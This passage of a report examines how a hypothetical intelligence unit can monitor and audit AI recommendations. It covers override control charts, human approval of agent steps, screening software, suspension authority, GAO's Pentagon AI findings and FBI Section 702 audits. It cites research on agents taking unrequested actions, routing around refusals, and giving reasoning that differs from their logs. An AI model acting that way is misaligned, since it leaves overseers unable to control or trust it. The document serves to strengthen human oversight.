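A control chart is a graph of a regular measurement, with limits that show how far it normally varies by chance. Suppose the unit gives all 4,000 recommendations a full review and its careful staff override 252 of them, or 6.3%. If n is the number of recommendations and p is the share that reviewers override, the usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

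limits = np ± 3 × √(np(1 − p)) = 252 ± 46

The normal range is therefore about 206 to 298 overrides a day. Chance alone would take the count outside these limits about once a year. Real cases are less independent than the formula assumes, because one outdated map can produce thirty doubtful targets in an afternoon. The unit should compare the limits with several months of its own counts and widen them if necessary. It should also adjust them for the number of recommendations each day. On a day with 6,000 recommendations, the normal range is about 322 to 434, so 280 overrides would be a warning.

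Suppose the count of overrides drops to 120. Fewer errors alone would not explain the drop, because reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of correct recommendations would still override 200 even if all 4,000 were right. Improvements in the system could explain the drop only if the software also presented its evidence so much more clearly that reviewers wrongly rejected only 3%.

The other possibility is that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. If two thirds of them worked like the hurried staff, the unit would also record about 120 overrides, but it would accept about 51 wrong recommendations a day instead of 24.

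The chart looks the same either way, but the day's 30 test cases would probably show the difference. Careful staff catch about 21 of them on average, while the partly hurried staff would catch about 11. Later outcomes can also show which explanation is right, but they may take weeks to arrive. Until the unit knows, it should not congratulate the supplier or cut the number of reviewers.

A normal number of overrides can also be misleading. If the number of errors doubles to 160 a day and a quarter of the reviewers start to hurry, the reviewers as a whole will override about 246 recommendations, close to the usual 252, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept will rise from 24 to 68. The unit therefore needs a chart of test-case results beside the chart of overrides.

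### Errors that stay inside the limits

A slow rise in the error rate can go unnoticed for a long time because overrides stay within the limits. If the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, after a year the unit has 128 errors a day instead of 80. Careful reviewers then override about 283 recommendations a day, which is still normal on the chart, but they accept 38 wrong ones instead of 24. If the unit recalculates its limits every month from recent figures, the limits will rise with the errors.

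A running total is better at revealing gradual change. Each day the software adds the difference between the actual count and 252. Ten extra overrides a day are easy to miss, but after 30 days they add up to 300, and chance would rarely take the total past 250. Someone also has to choose the original baseline, and the unit has to keep it. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report asked how to set baselines and the deviations that should trigger a review.

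An error can also affect too few people to change the total noticeably. Suppose an update makes the software wrong half the time for 40 travellers a day whose names come from one language. This adds about 19 errors and 12 overrides, raising total overrides to about 264. A separate chart for those 40 travellers would show the fault at once, because reviewers would override about 15 recommendations instead of the usual two or three.

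But the unit must already suspect that the group matters. If it draws 100 such charts to be safe, one of them will give a false alarm by chance about every four days. The unit can ask for a second day's figures before treating a small group's alarm as real, except when the group faces strikes or detention.

Finally, for many recommendations, the agency never learns whether they were right. After a strike in hostile territory, there may be no way to establish who was in the building. A person on a watchlist may never travel, and an intercept that the software ranked last stays unread. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct answers for systems in use are often late, expensive or unavailable.

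The cases whose outcomes are known may differ systematically from the rest. If border officers search only the travellers whom the software flags, they learn how many of those carried contraband but not how many of the others did. Where the law allows it, the unit can also search a few unflagged travellers at random. Strikes have no equivalent check, so a chart of "confirmed errors" in strikes mostly shows how hard the agency looked for them.

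### Who may suspend the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring and the power to intervene as separate requirements, and a person may be able to monitor a system without being able to intervene. An analyst who sees errors double at three in the morning may hesitate to report it if she has to wake a commander who is waiting for targets.

| Signal | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
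| One measure leaves its limits | Examine 30 recent cases within the hour | Duty officer |
| Test-case detection also falls, or errors cluster in one kind of case | Add a second reader and return to the previous model version | Duty officer, who tells the unit's head |
| A confirmed fault could cause another wrong strike, raid or search, or the logs stop | Suspend the affected kind of recommendation | Duty officer, without asking permission |
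| Tests show that the repair worked | Restart | Unit's head, in writing |

This scheme makes stopping the system easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary halt usually wastes a few hours, while a faulty system can repeat the same mistake all night. The argument is weaker during an offensive, when a halt may let a real launcher fire, and it does not hold for a missile defence system that has to react in seconds. The commander should therefore be able to overrule the duty officer, but only with a signed reason that an auditor can later read.

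The duty officer also has to deal with recommendations that have already left the unit. If the records include the model version, he can find every open case from the faulty version and recall it before a crew acts on it.

The previous version of the model may then be good enough to continue the work, if it did not share the fault. Otherwise people have to do the work themselves. If an analyst needs two hours to prepare a recommendation from raw sources, the unit's 134 reviewers can produce about 400 a day, a tenth of the usual number. That is enough for the 200 strikes and raids and the most urgent searches, but little else. The head of the unit should set this order of priority beforehand and tell the units that depend on the recommendations.

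It also assumes that the reviewers still know how to do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that people who use automated systems for long periods lose some of the skills needed to supervise them, and recommend that staff regularly do the work without AI. One such day a month would take about 5% of a reviewer's working time and would also show whether two hours is a realistic estimate.

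### When the system is an agent

An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, such as searching databases, running programs or sending messages. An agent in the unit might look up a phone number, request drone footage, compare the footage with a map and draft a strike proposal. A person could approve every step, only the irreversible ones, the plan before the agent starts, or the finished proposal.

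Approving every step is rarely practical. If each of the unit's 4,000 daily recommendations takes an agent 40 steps, reviewers would have to check 160,000 steps a day. At 20 seconds per step, this would take 149 reviewers, while 134 could spend 12 minutes on each finished recommendation. Many organisations avoid the problem by letting agents take only a few steps at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

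The same paper describes a comparison of two agents whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. If the unit reviewed those shares of its recommendations at 12 minutes each, it would need 53 reviewers for the first agent and 40 for the second. An agency should ask a supplier how much review an agent needs, because the agent's accuracy score may be a poor guide to that.

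People also approve too much when software asks for approval often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

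Other participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the software asked them about. Yet participants in all conditions felt they had a lot of control.

The tasks were low-stakes consumer errands, and some of the unrequested actions looked helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved. Excluding that call, participants who were asked to approve each action let through 32% of the unrequested ones instead of 40%. Intelligence analysts have more training and more to lose, so their rate could be much lower. But the finding about rules applies to agencies too. If a directive requires staff to be asked about everything sensitive,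 they still have to decide each case as it comes up.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so repeated approval doesn't show that they trust it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An officer can't give meaningful approval if the request shows only "run query 14", however much time she has.

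Seeing a task fail seems to help reviewers catch defects in later work, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an agent's work for defects that produced no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the research on rare events and suggest that a warning after an incident will not keep reviewers alert for long.

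According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that software should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. These companies sell agents and profit when the agents interrupt less, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In the model, referring more actions to the reviewer can make the overall result less safe, although nobody tested this on real reviewers.

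The unit's two most useful approvals are probably the one before the agent starts and the one at the end, before anything irreversible happens. In the first, an official approves the agent's purpose, the databases it may read and the actions it may never take. In the second, a reviewer checks the whole proposal against the raw evidence. The official should define the purpose narrowly, because an agent can stay inside its permissions and still do something nobody asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. A refusal should therefore cover both the particular command and what the agent is trying to achieve with it.

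### Software that screens the records

No person can read 160,000 steps a day, so agencies will use software to screen them. The software is most dependable for checks that need no judgement. It can detect that a record is missing, that an agent opened a database outside its task, that nobody approved the model version in use, or that a reviewer clicked "accept" before the footage had loaded. It can also compare an agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If the two differ, the log should take priority because, as they also point out, a model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of why it acted.

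Judging whether a step was harmful is harder. Suppose 16 of the 160,000 steps are harmful, and a second AI system flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 14 harmful steps and 1,600 harmless ones. Spending twelve minutes on each flag would occupy 54 reviewers, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to a harmful step. Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare. If the reviewers also miss 30%, the unit will catch about 10 of the 16 harmful steps, even though the software flags 90% of them.

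The unit could reduce the number of flags by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more. Yan measured a related trade-off in a program that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. When a rule was supposed to block one kind of tool, the program let through 14% of the tools the rule covered. Sending doubtful cases to a person cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It did not correct mistakes the program made with high confidence.

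Even if screening is perfect, a person must still decide whether to approve the actions it flags. In another part of the experiment, a model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An agency that buys screening software should also test it with planted faults, preferably ones the supplier has not seen, since a screening model from the agent's supplier may share the agent's blind spots.

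### The costs of keeping watch

A good log of what reviewers saw is dangerous to keep because it contains copies of intercepts, faces and the names of people the agency cleared. A foreign service that stole it would learn whom the agency watches and how. The unit can limit the number of copies by storing a reference to each source and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted photograph, so the unit should probably keep full copies for strikes and raids and delete most others once it has followed up its sample.

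Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times and override rates is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Tracking may also make the review times less reliable. Once reviewers know that anything under ten minutes looks careless, some will leave a case open without working on it. Reporting the figures by shift, and keeping individual records out of appraisals, would reduce the temptation to do this. But the unit would then find it harder to notice an exhausted reviewer who accepts every recommendation, unless her supervisor can see her individual figures in order to offer her a break.

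Secrecy can also keep evidence from the people who monitor the system. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to named staff. An observer may see that reviewers accepted 60 recommendations based on one source but not be allowed to read what the source said, which makes it hard to tell whether the source was wrong. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how to monitor a system on a network with no outside connection, where the supplier cannot see its model's failures.

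The agency could clear two observers for every compartment, though each extra person adds some risk of a leak. Where it refuses, staff inside the compartment can calculate the same measures and pass on only the totals. Those totals would reveal a sudden change, but the observer would have to trust the people whose work he is meant to check. The unit's head should at least know what share of recommendations no outside observer can examine, and should not let that share include most of the strikes.

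## Auditing whether the oversight works

The people who monitor the hypothetical unit work for its head, who may not want to hear that reviewers have stopped checking. An outside auditor can report the problem to someone else. Her access to records depends on which auditing body sent her. Most of these bodies can only recommend changes.

### Who can look inside a security agency

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | Main limit |
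|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Documents, including from contractors | Some agency heads can block an audit |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records of most federal agencies | Records, through a lawsuit if necessary | Cannot sue for foreign intelligence records |
| Committees of Congress | What agencies report and witnesses tell them | Testimony and documents; they can also refuse money | Must know what to ask for |
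| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Surveillance procedures and reported violations | Changes to the procedures | Covers surveillance only |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of counterterrorism programmes | Agency records | Gives advice only |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants, records and the services' systems | Information and technical help | Does not cover most military AI |
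| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | National security work in any federal department | Almost all records except cabinet secrets | Recommends only |
| Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Intelligence agencies' records and premises | Documents and testimony under oath | Recommends only |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | The two intelligence services' systems | Records, testimony and a halt to some cyber operations | Can order a halt only in some cases |

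US inspectors general usually have the best access. But the secretary of defense, the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the CIA director can each stop certain audits by their own inspector general on national security grounds, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump fired about seventeen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

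Two months earlier, that department's inspector general (DoD OIG) had published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which covers how the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer governs and buys AI. In the evaluation, a recommendation is "resolved" once managers agree to it or propose a remedy, and "closed" only when the inspector general has verified that they carried it out. The inspector general had closed one of the evaluation's two recommendations.

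GAO audits the executive branch for Congress. In 2025, when it reviewed federal agencies' inventories of their AI uses, it noted that the Defense Department is exempt from submitting one. An auditor who wants to sample military AI projects therefore has to ask the department for the list.

The surveillance court is the only US body in the table that can make an agency change its procedures before continuing. The court hears mostly from the government, which also reports violations to it. To balance this, outside lawyers now comment on the procedures every year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog summarising the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's latest report on surveillance.

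The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump fired its Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of those he fired are suing, and James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump dismissed them without cause. In November 2026 their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office to keep it independent, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. Such arguments were harder to win by then because the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* had expanded the president's power to remove executive officials, with few exceptions, according to KATC's *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Members whom the president can fire at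 any time can still read the files, but they have more reason to be careful about what they publish.

Some auditors abroad can follow a case across agencies. If a Canadian traveller's name passes from an intelligence service to the border agency and the federal police, NSIRA can examine all three. A US inspector general can generally examine only one agency. The Dutch committee has the most direct power. Since 2024 it has been able to order the country's two intelligence services to end certain cyber operations and destroy the data, though the services can appeal.

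In Britain, the commissioner's judges approve warrants under the double lock, and his inspectors later check how the services used them. The inspectors therefore know the warrants unusually well, but they may have to question a colleague's approval. Most military AI falls outside the commissioner's work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's progress on responsible AI, including an ethics panel that has offered advice and challenge since 2021. The ministry's own responsible officers produced the report, so it is not an audit, but an auditor could use it as a list of what to check.

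### GAO's report on ten military AI projects

On October 14, 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an unusually close look at how the Defense Department oversees its AI, which the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested in 2024. The report covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and AI Officer writes the guidance, and the armed forces and defence agencies carry it out.

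The tenets include oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring", but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that "it's a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included target-recognition software and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers. Seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

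Nine of the ten had set up an oversight body in their guidance or had begun to, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. At least two had therefore set up a body, or begun to, without starting to define what it would do.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous blog post that links to the report, adds two answers from the survey. The Air Force complained that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. If that is true beyond the Marine Corps, staff have the least help with classified systems, which are also the hardest for outsiders to examine.

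The office that is supposed to help them is small. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who used to report to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Officials counted 378 AI projects across the department and thought there were probably more, although the armed forces do most of the work themselves.

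Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The council where parts of the department discuss this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the ten parts surveyed had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with.

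GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter defining its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. It had carried out neither by October 22, which means little after eight days. Its record on older recommendations is more worrying. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the department could not fully identify the members of its AI workforce, and asked for a timeline for identifying them. The department still had not produced one by 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on the workforce and on the division of responsibilities.

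In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for accepting more risk, saying the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In its 2022 plan, the department took a different view, that people adopt AI faster when they have grounds to trust it. A charter and seven more employees would also cause very little delay.

### What a sample of ten can show

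GAO warned that its ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. It took one case from each of ten organisations instead of drawing them at random from the 378, so a small agency counted as much as the Army.

Even a random sample of ten projects would give only a very rough estimate of the total. If three of the ten had officials who did not know about monitoring, the share across the department could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, or about 25 to 250 projects. If all ten officials had said yes, as many as a quarter of all projects could still have lacked monitoring.

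But ten cases are enough to show that some officials who build military AI don't know who will oversee it. GAO can also use the survey to decide what to examine next, such as whether staff on classified networks have the tools they need.

The answers reflect what officials knew and planned. "Don't know" may mean the project was at an early stage, as some were, or that another office would do the monitoring. A "yes" may refer to a chart that nobody checks. The answers were more than a year old when GAO published them, although it updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026. To find out whether monitoring works, an auditor would have to visit the seven projects whose officials answered yes, ask for last month's alarms and see what, if anything, staff did about them.

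### Checking every search of surveillance data

The FBI's searches of surveillance data offer a precedent for auditing many small decisions. People, not AI, run these searches, but each one leaves a record that an auditor can check against a rule.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies collect the message too, and the FBI can later search the data for that American. An agent must have reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Since 2024 the law has also required a written justification and, with some exceptions, approval from a supervisor or lawyer before the search.

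The Justice Department must review every FBI search for an American within 180 days. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the department does these reviews weekly, and that an internal FBI office also reviews all these searches and a sample of others. According to an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the department reports each violation to the surveillance court and Congress, and the employee involved immediately loses access to the raw data for a time.

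This is possible because there are few searches. The number rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in the year to November 2025, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). That is about 143 a week, which one auditor could check in five days at 12 minutes each. The invented unit issues 7,413 recommendations in less than two days. Auditing all of its recommendations in the same way would take a second staff as large as the one needed for full review, with 134 people on duty each day and 223 on the payroll.

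Compliance has improved a great deal. In May 2023 the FBI's internal auditors announced that, after reforms in 2021 and 2022, 96% of the searches they had checked followed the rules. HSToday, which published the announcement, describes this as a "14% improvement" on the first audit. If that means percentage points, the earlier figure would have been about 82%. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 98.6% compliance for the year to April 2025, and the official fact sheet of March 2026 gives 98.9%. At that rate and the 2025 volume, about 80 searches a year would break the rules.

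It is hard to say how much the audits contributed, because the FBI also made several other changes. It changed its search software early on so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it later introduced yearly training and made field office leaders' bonuses depend partly on compliance. Congress had ordered the inspector general to examine the results after years of violations, and DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) recalls "a large number of noncompliant queries". The inspector general noted that compliance improved after the FBI let only lawyers approve searches for Americans. FBI leaders had considered letting some supervisors approve them again, but told DOJ OIG that they had decided against it for now.

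The inspector general's review covered only one year, and he could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", as Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports. He also found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and that the bureau was merging it into another division.

The FBI checks other intrusive decisions much less often. An "assessment" is an inquiry that agents can open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on its own staff to report when they break the rules on assessments. The FBI thought self-reporting probably missed violations, but it had not looked into whether other tools could find them. The Justice Department visits each field office about every four years and audits a sample, so an agent who opened an improper assessment could have moved to another city before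 the audit.

### Searches that were missing from the log

In March 2026 the surveillance court ruled on search filters that let an analyst run a broad search and then narrow the results to one American's messages. The ruling is secret, but according to New York Times reporting summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court found that this amounted to a search for that American. The analysts had not obtained the approval or kept the records that the law requires for such a search. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but let the surveillance continue for another year.

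Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is sharply critical of the government, reports that nobody audited the filtered searches or included them in the yearly count because the agencies did not log them as searches. FBI Director Kash Patel could still tell Congress that the bureau had a "continuous double audit" and more than 99% compliance. Both auditors could have done their work perfectly, but the list they received left out the filtered searches.

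The number of filtered searches is not public. If there were 1,000 in a year and none had the required approval, adding them to the 7,413 logged searches would lower overall compliance from 98.9% to 87%.

If the narrowing tool lets an analyst pull out one American's correspondence, that American loses the same privacy as in an ordinary search. The government can still argue that an analyst who filters messages he has already retrieved lawfully isn't collecting anything new and may end up reading fewer of them. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing. The law required the government to publish the court's reasoning, at least in summary, by September 13, but it had not done so by late October.

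Congress has considered adding a third check. A bill that passed the House in April would have required the intelligence director's office to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Senate voted in June not to take it up, and Section 702 expired a week later, though the court's order allows collection until March 2027. A third review of the same log might catch a few more bad justifications, but it could not find searches missing from the log.

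Auditors can find missing entries by working backwards from the result. In the invented unit, an auditor would start with the strikes and traveller searches that were carried out, then look for the review that should have preceded each one. If she counts 200 of these actions and finds 188 reviews, 12 bypassed the process. She should also ask for a list of every route by which an official can act on the software's output, including urgent procedures and uses exempt under a waiver, because a route that bypasses review lowers the compliance figure only if somebody includes it.

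The National Security Agency collects most of the Section 702 data. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* reports that the agency's inspector general found it had not finished building a system to block improper searches for Americans. Blocking an improper search is better than finding it in an audit, but auditors then have to test the block as well.

### How many decisions to sample

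With 1.46 million recommendations a year, the unit's auditors have to work from samples. If a share p of decisions is faulty, the probability that a random sample of n decisions contains no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one fault, the auditor needs a sample for which that probability is 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The table assumes that an auditor spends an hour on each decision and has the same 1,320 working hours a year as a reviewer.

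| The fault occurs once in | Decisions to examine | Auditors needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 23 |

By the same formula, an auditor who examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. In this unit, 1% is still 14,600 decisions a year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions happens 146 times a year, and an auditor who examines 300 cases will almost certainly miss it.

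A sample of 300 is also too small to tell good reviewers from poor ones. Suppose she is looking for wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted. The careful staff described earlier make 24 such mistakes a day and the hurried staff 64, so in 300 decisions she should expect about two from the careful staff and five from the hurried. If she finds none, the staff are probably careful, but three would be about equally likely from either staff. In 2,000 decisions she should expect 12 from the careful staff and 32 from the hurried, a large enough difference to tell them apart. Checking that many takes one and a half auditors a year.

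An overall sample also contains few of the decisions that matter most. Strikes and raids make up 5% of the unit's recommendations, so a sample of 300 includes about 15. Even if all 15 are sound, the fault rate for strikes and raids could still be as high as 18%. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of 300 strike and raid recommendations. She can accept a much smaller sample of suggestions about which intercept to read next.

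These figures assume that she recognises every fault in the decisions she checks. If she misses 30% of them, as the unit's careful reviewers do, finding no faults in 300 decisions shows only that the fault rate is below about 1.4%. She also has to choose the cases herself, from the whole year. If the unit's head picks the week, he can pick a quiet one, and a fault that lasted for three days in August will not appear in a sample from March.

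Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults. Twenty-three auditors would cost more than most inspectors general could justify for one unit, and they would find three examples on average. Complaints from travellers, reports of near misses and contradictions between databases will usually lead auditors to such a fault sooner, but they can't show how common it is.

### Whether a review took place and whether it was sound

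An auditor can establish from the log that a review took place, but she has to go back to the evidence to judge whether the review was sound.

| Evidence that a review took place | Evidence that it was sound |
|---|---|
| A named, trained reviewer decided before anyone acted | A second examiner, who can't see her verdict, reaches the same one from the raw sources |
| The log lists the sources she opened and for how long | Those sources could have exposed an error |
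| She recorded a reason | The reason was true, relevant and independent of the software |
| The unit ran its test cases | Reviewers caught most of them and rejected few sound recommendations |
| The rules allow her to override | Overrides received a second look, and nobody penalised her for an honest mistake |

The officers' account of Lavender shows how much an audit of whether checks were done can differ from an audit of whether the targets were correctly identified. If the army had logged each 20-second check that a target was male, an auditor of procedure could have found that officers completed all of them. An auditor who listened to the calls and compared them with other intelligence would have asked whether the man on the phone was the militant or his brother.

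GAO's survey of the ten projects covers almost entirely procedure, as early audits often do, because an oversight body has to exist before anyone can assess whether it works. The FBI audits check procedure, such as whether a search had the required approval, but they also check judgement, such as whether the agent had good reason to expect the search to return foreign intelligence.

Auditors of human judgement first have to agree on the standard. In 2022 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that FBI lawyers and the department's national security lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions in the surveillance law, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). FBI staff had run searches that the department's overseers considered impermissible. When two groups disagree like this, they can count the same searches correctly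 and still report different compliance rates. The unit's auditors could give two people the same 100 decisions and compare their verdicts. If the two disagree on ten, a reported fault rate of 2% means very little until they have settled why.

Hindsight can also distort an audit, because an auditor who knows that a strike hit a clinic will find the warning signs in the file obvious. She should form a view before she learns the outcome, using only what was available to the reviewer at the time, including sources the reviewer could have opened but did not. An audit that counted only bad outcomes would punish reviewers whose sound decisions turned out badly and miss careless reviewers who were lucky.

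The two kinds of audit also need different people. Software can check all 1.46 million records for a missing name, a decision logged after the strike or a reason copied from the previous case. Judging whether a decision was sound takes someone who can interpret drone footage or understand an intercepted conversation in the original language, and who has clearance for the source. An inspector general's office may have no such person. It can borrow an analyst from another agency, but she may be reluctant to criticise colleagues she hopes to work with again, which is less of a concern for a retired analyst.

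Auditors should give the unit two figures, the share of actions with a review on record and the share of sampled reviews that were sound. If the first is 99% and the second is 94%, the unit's head knows that more reminders to complete the form won't help, and that the reviewers need better sources or more time.
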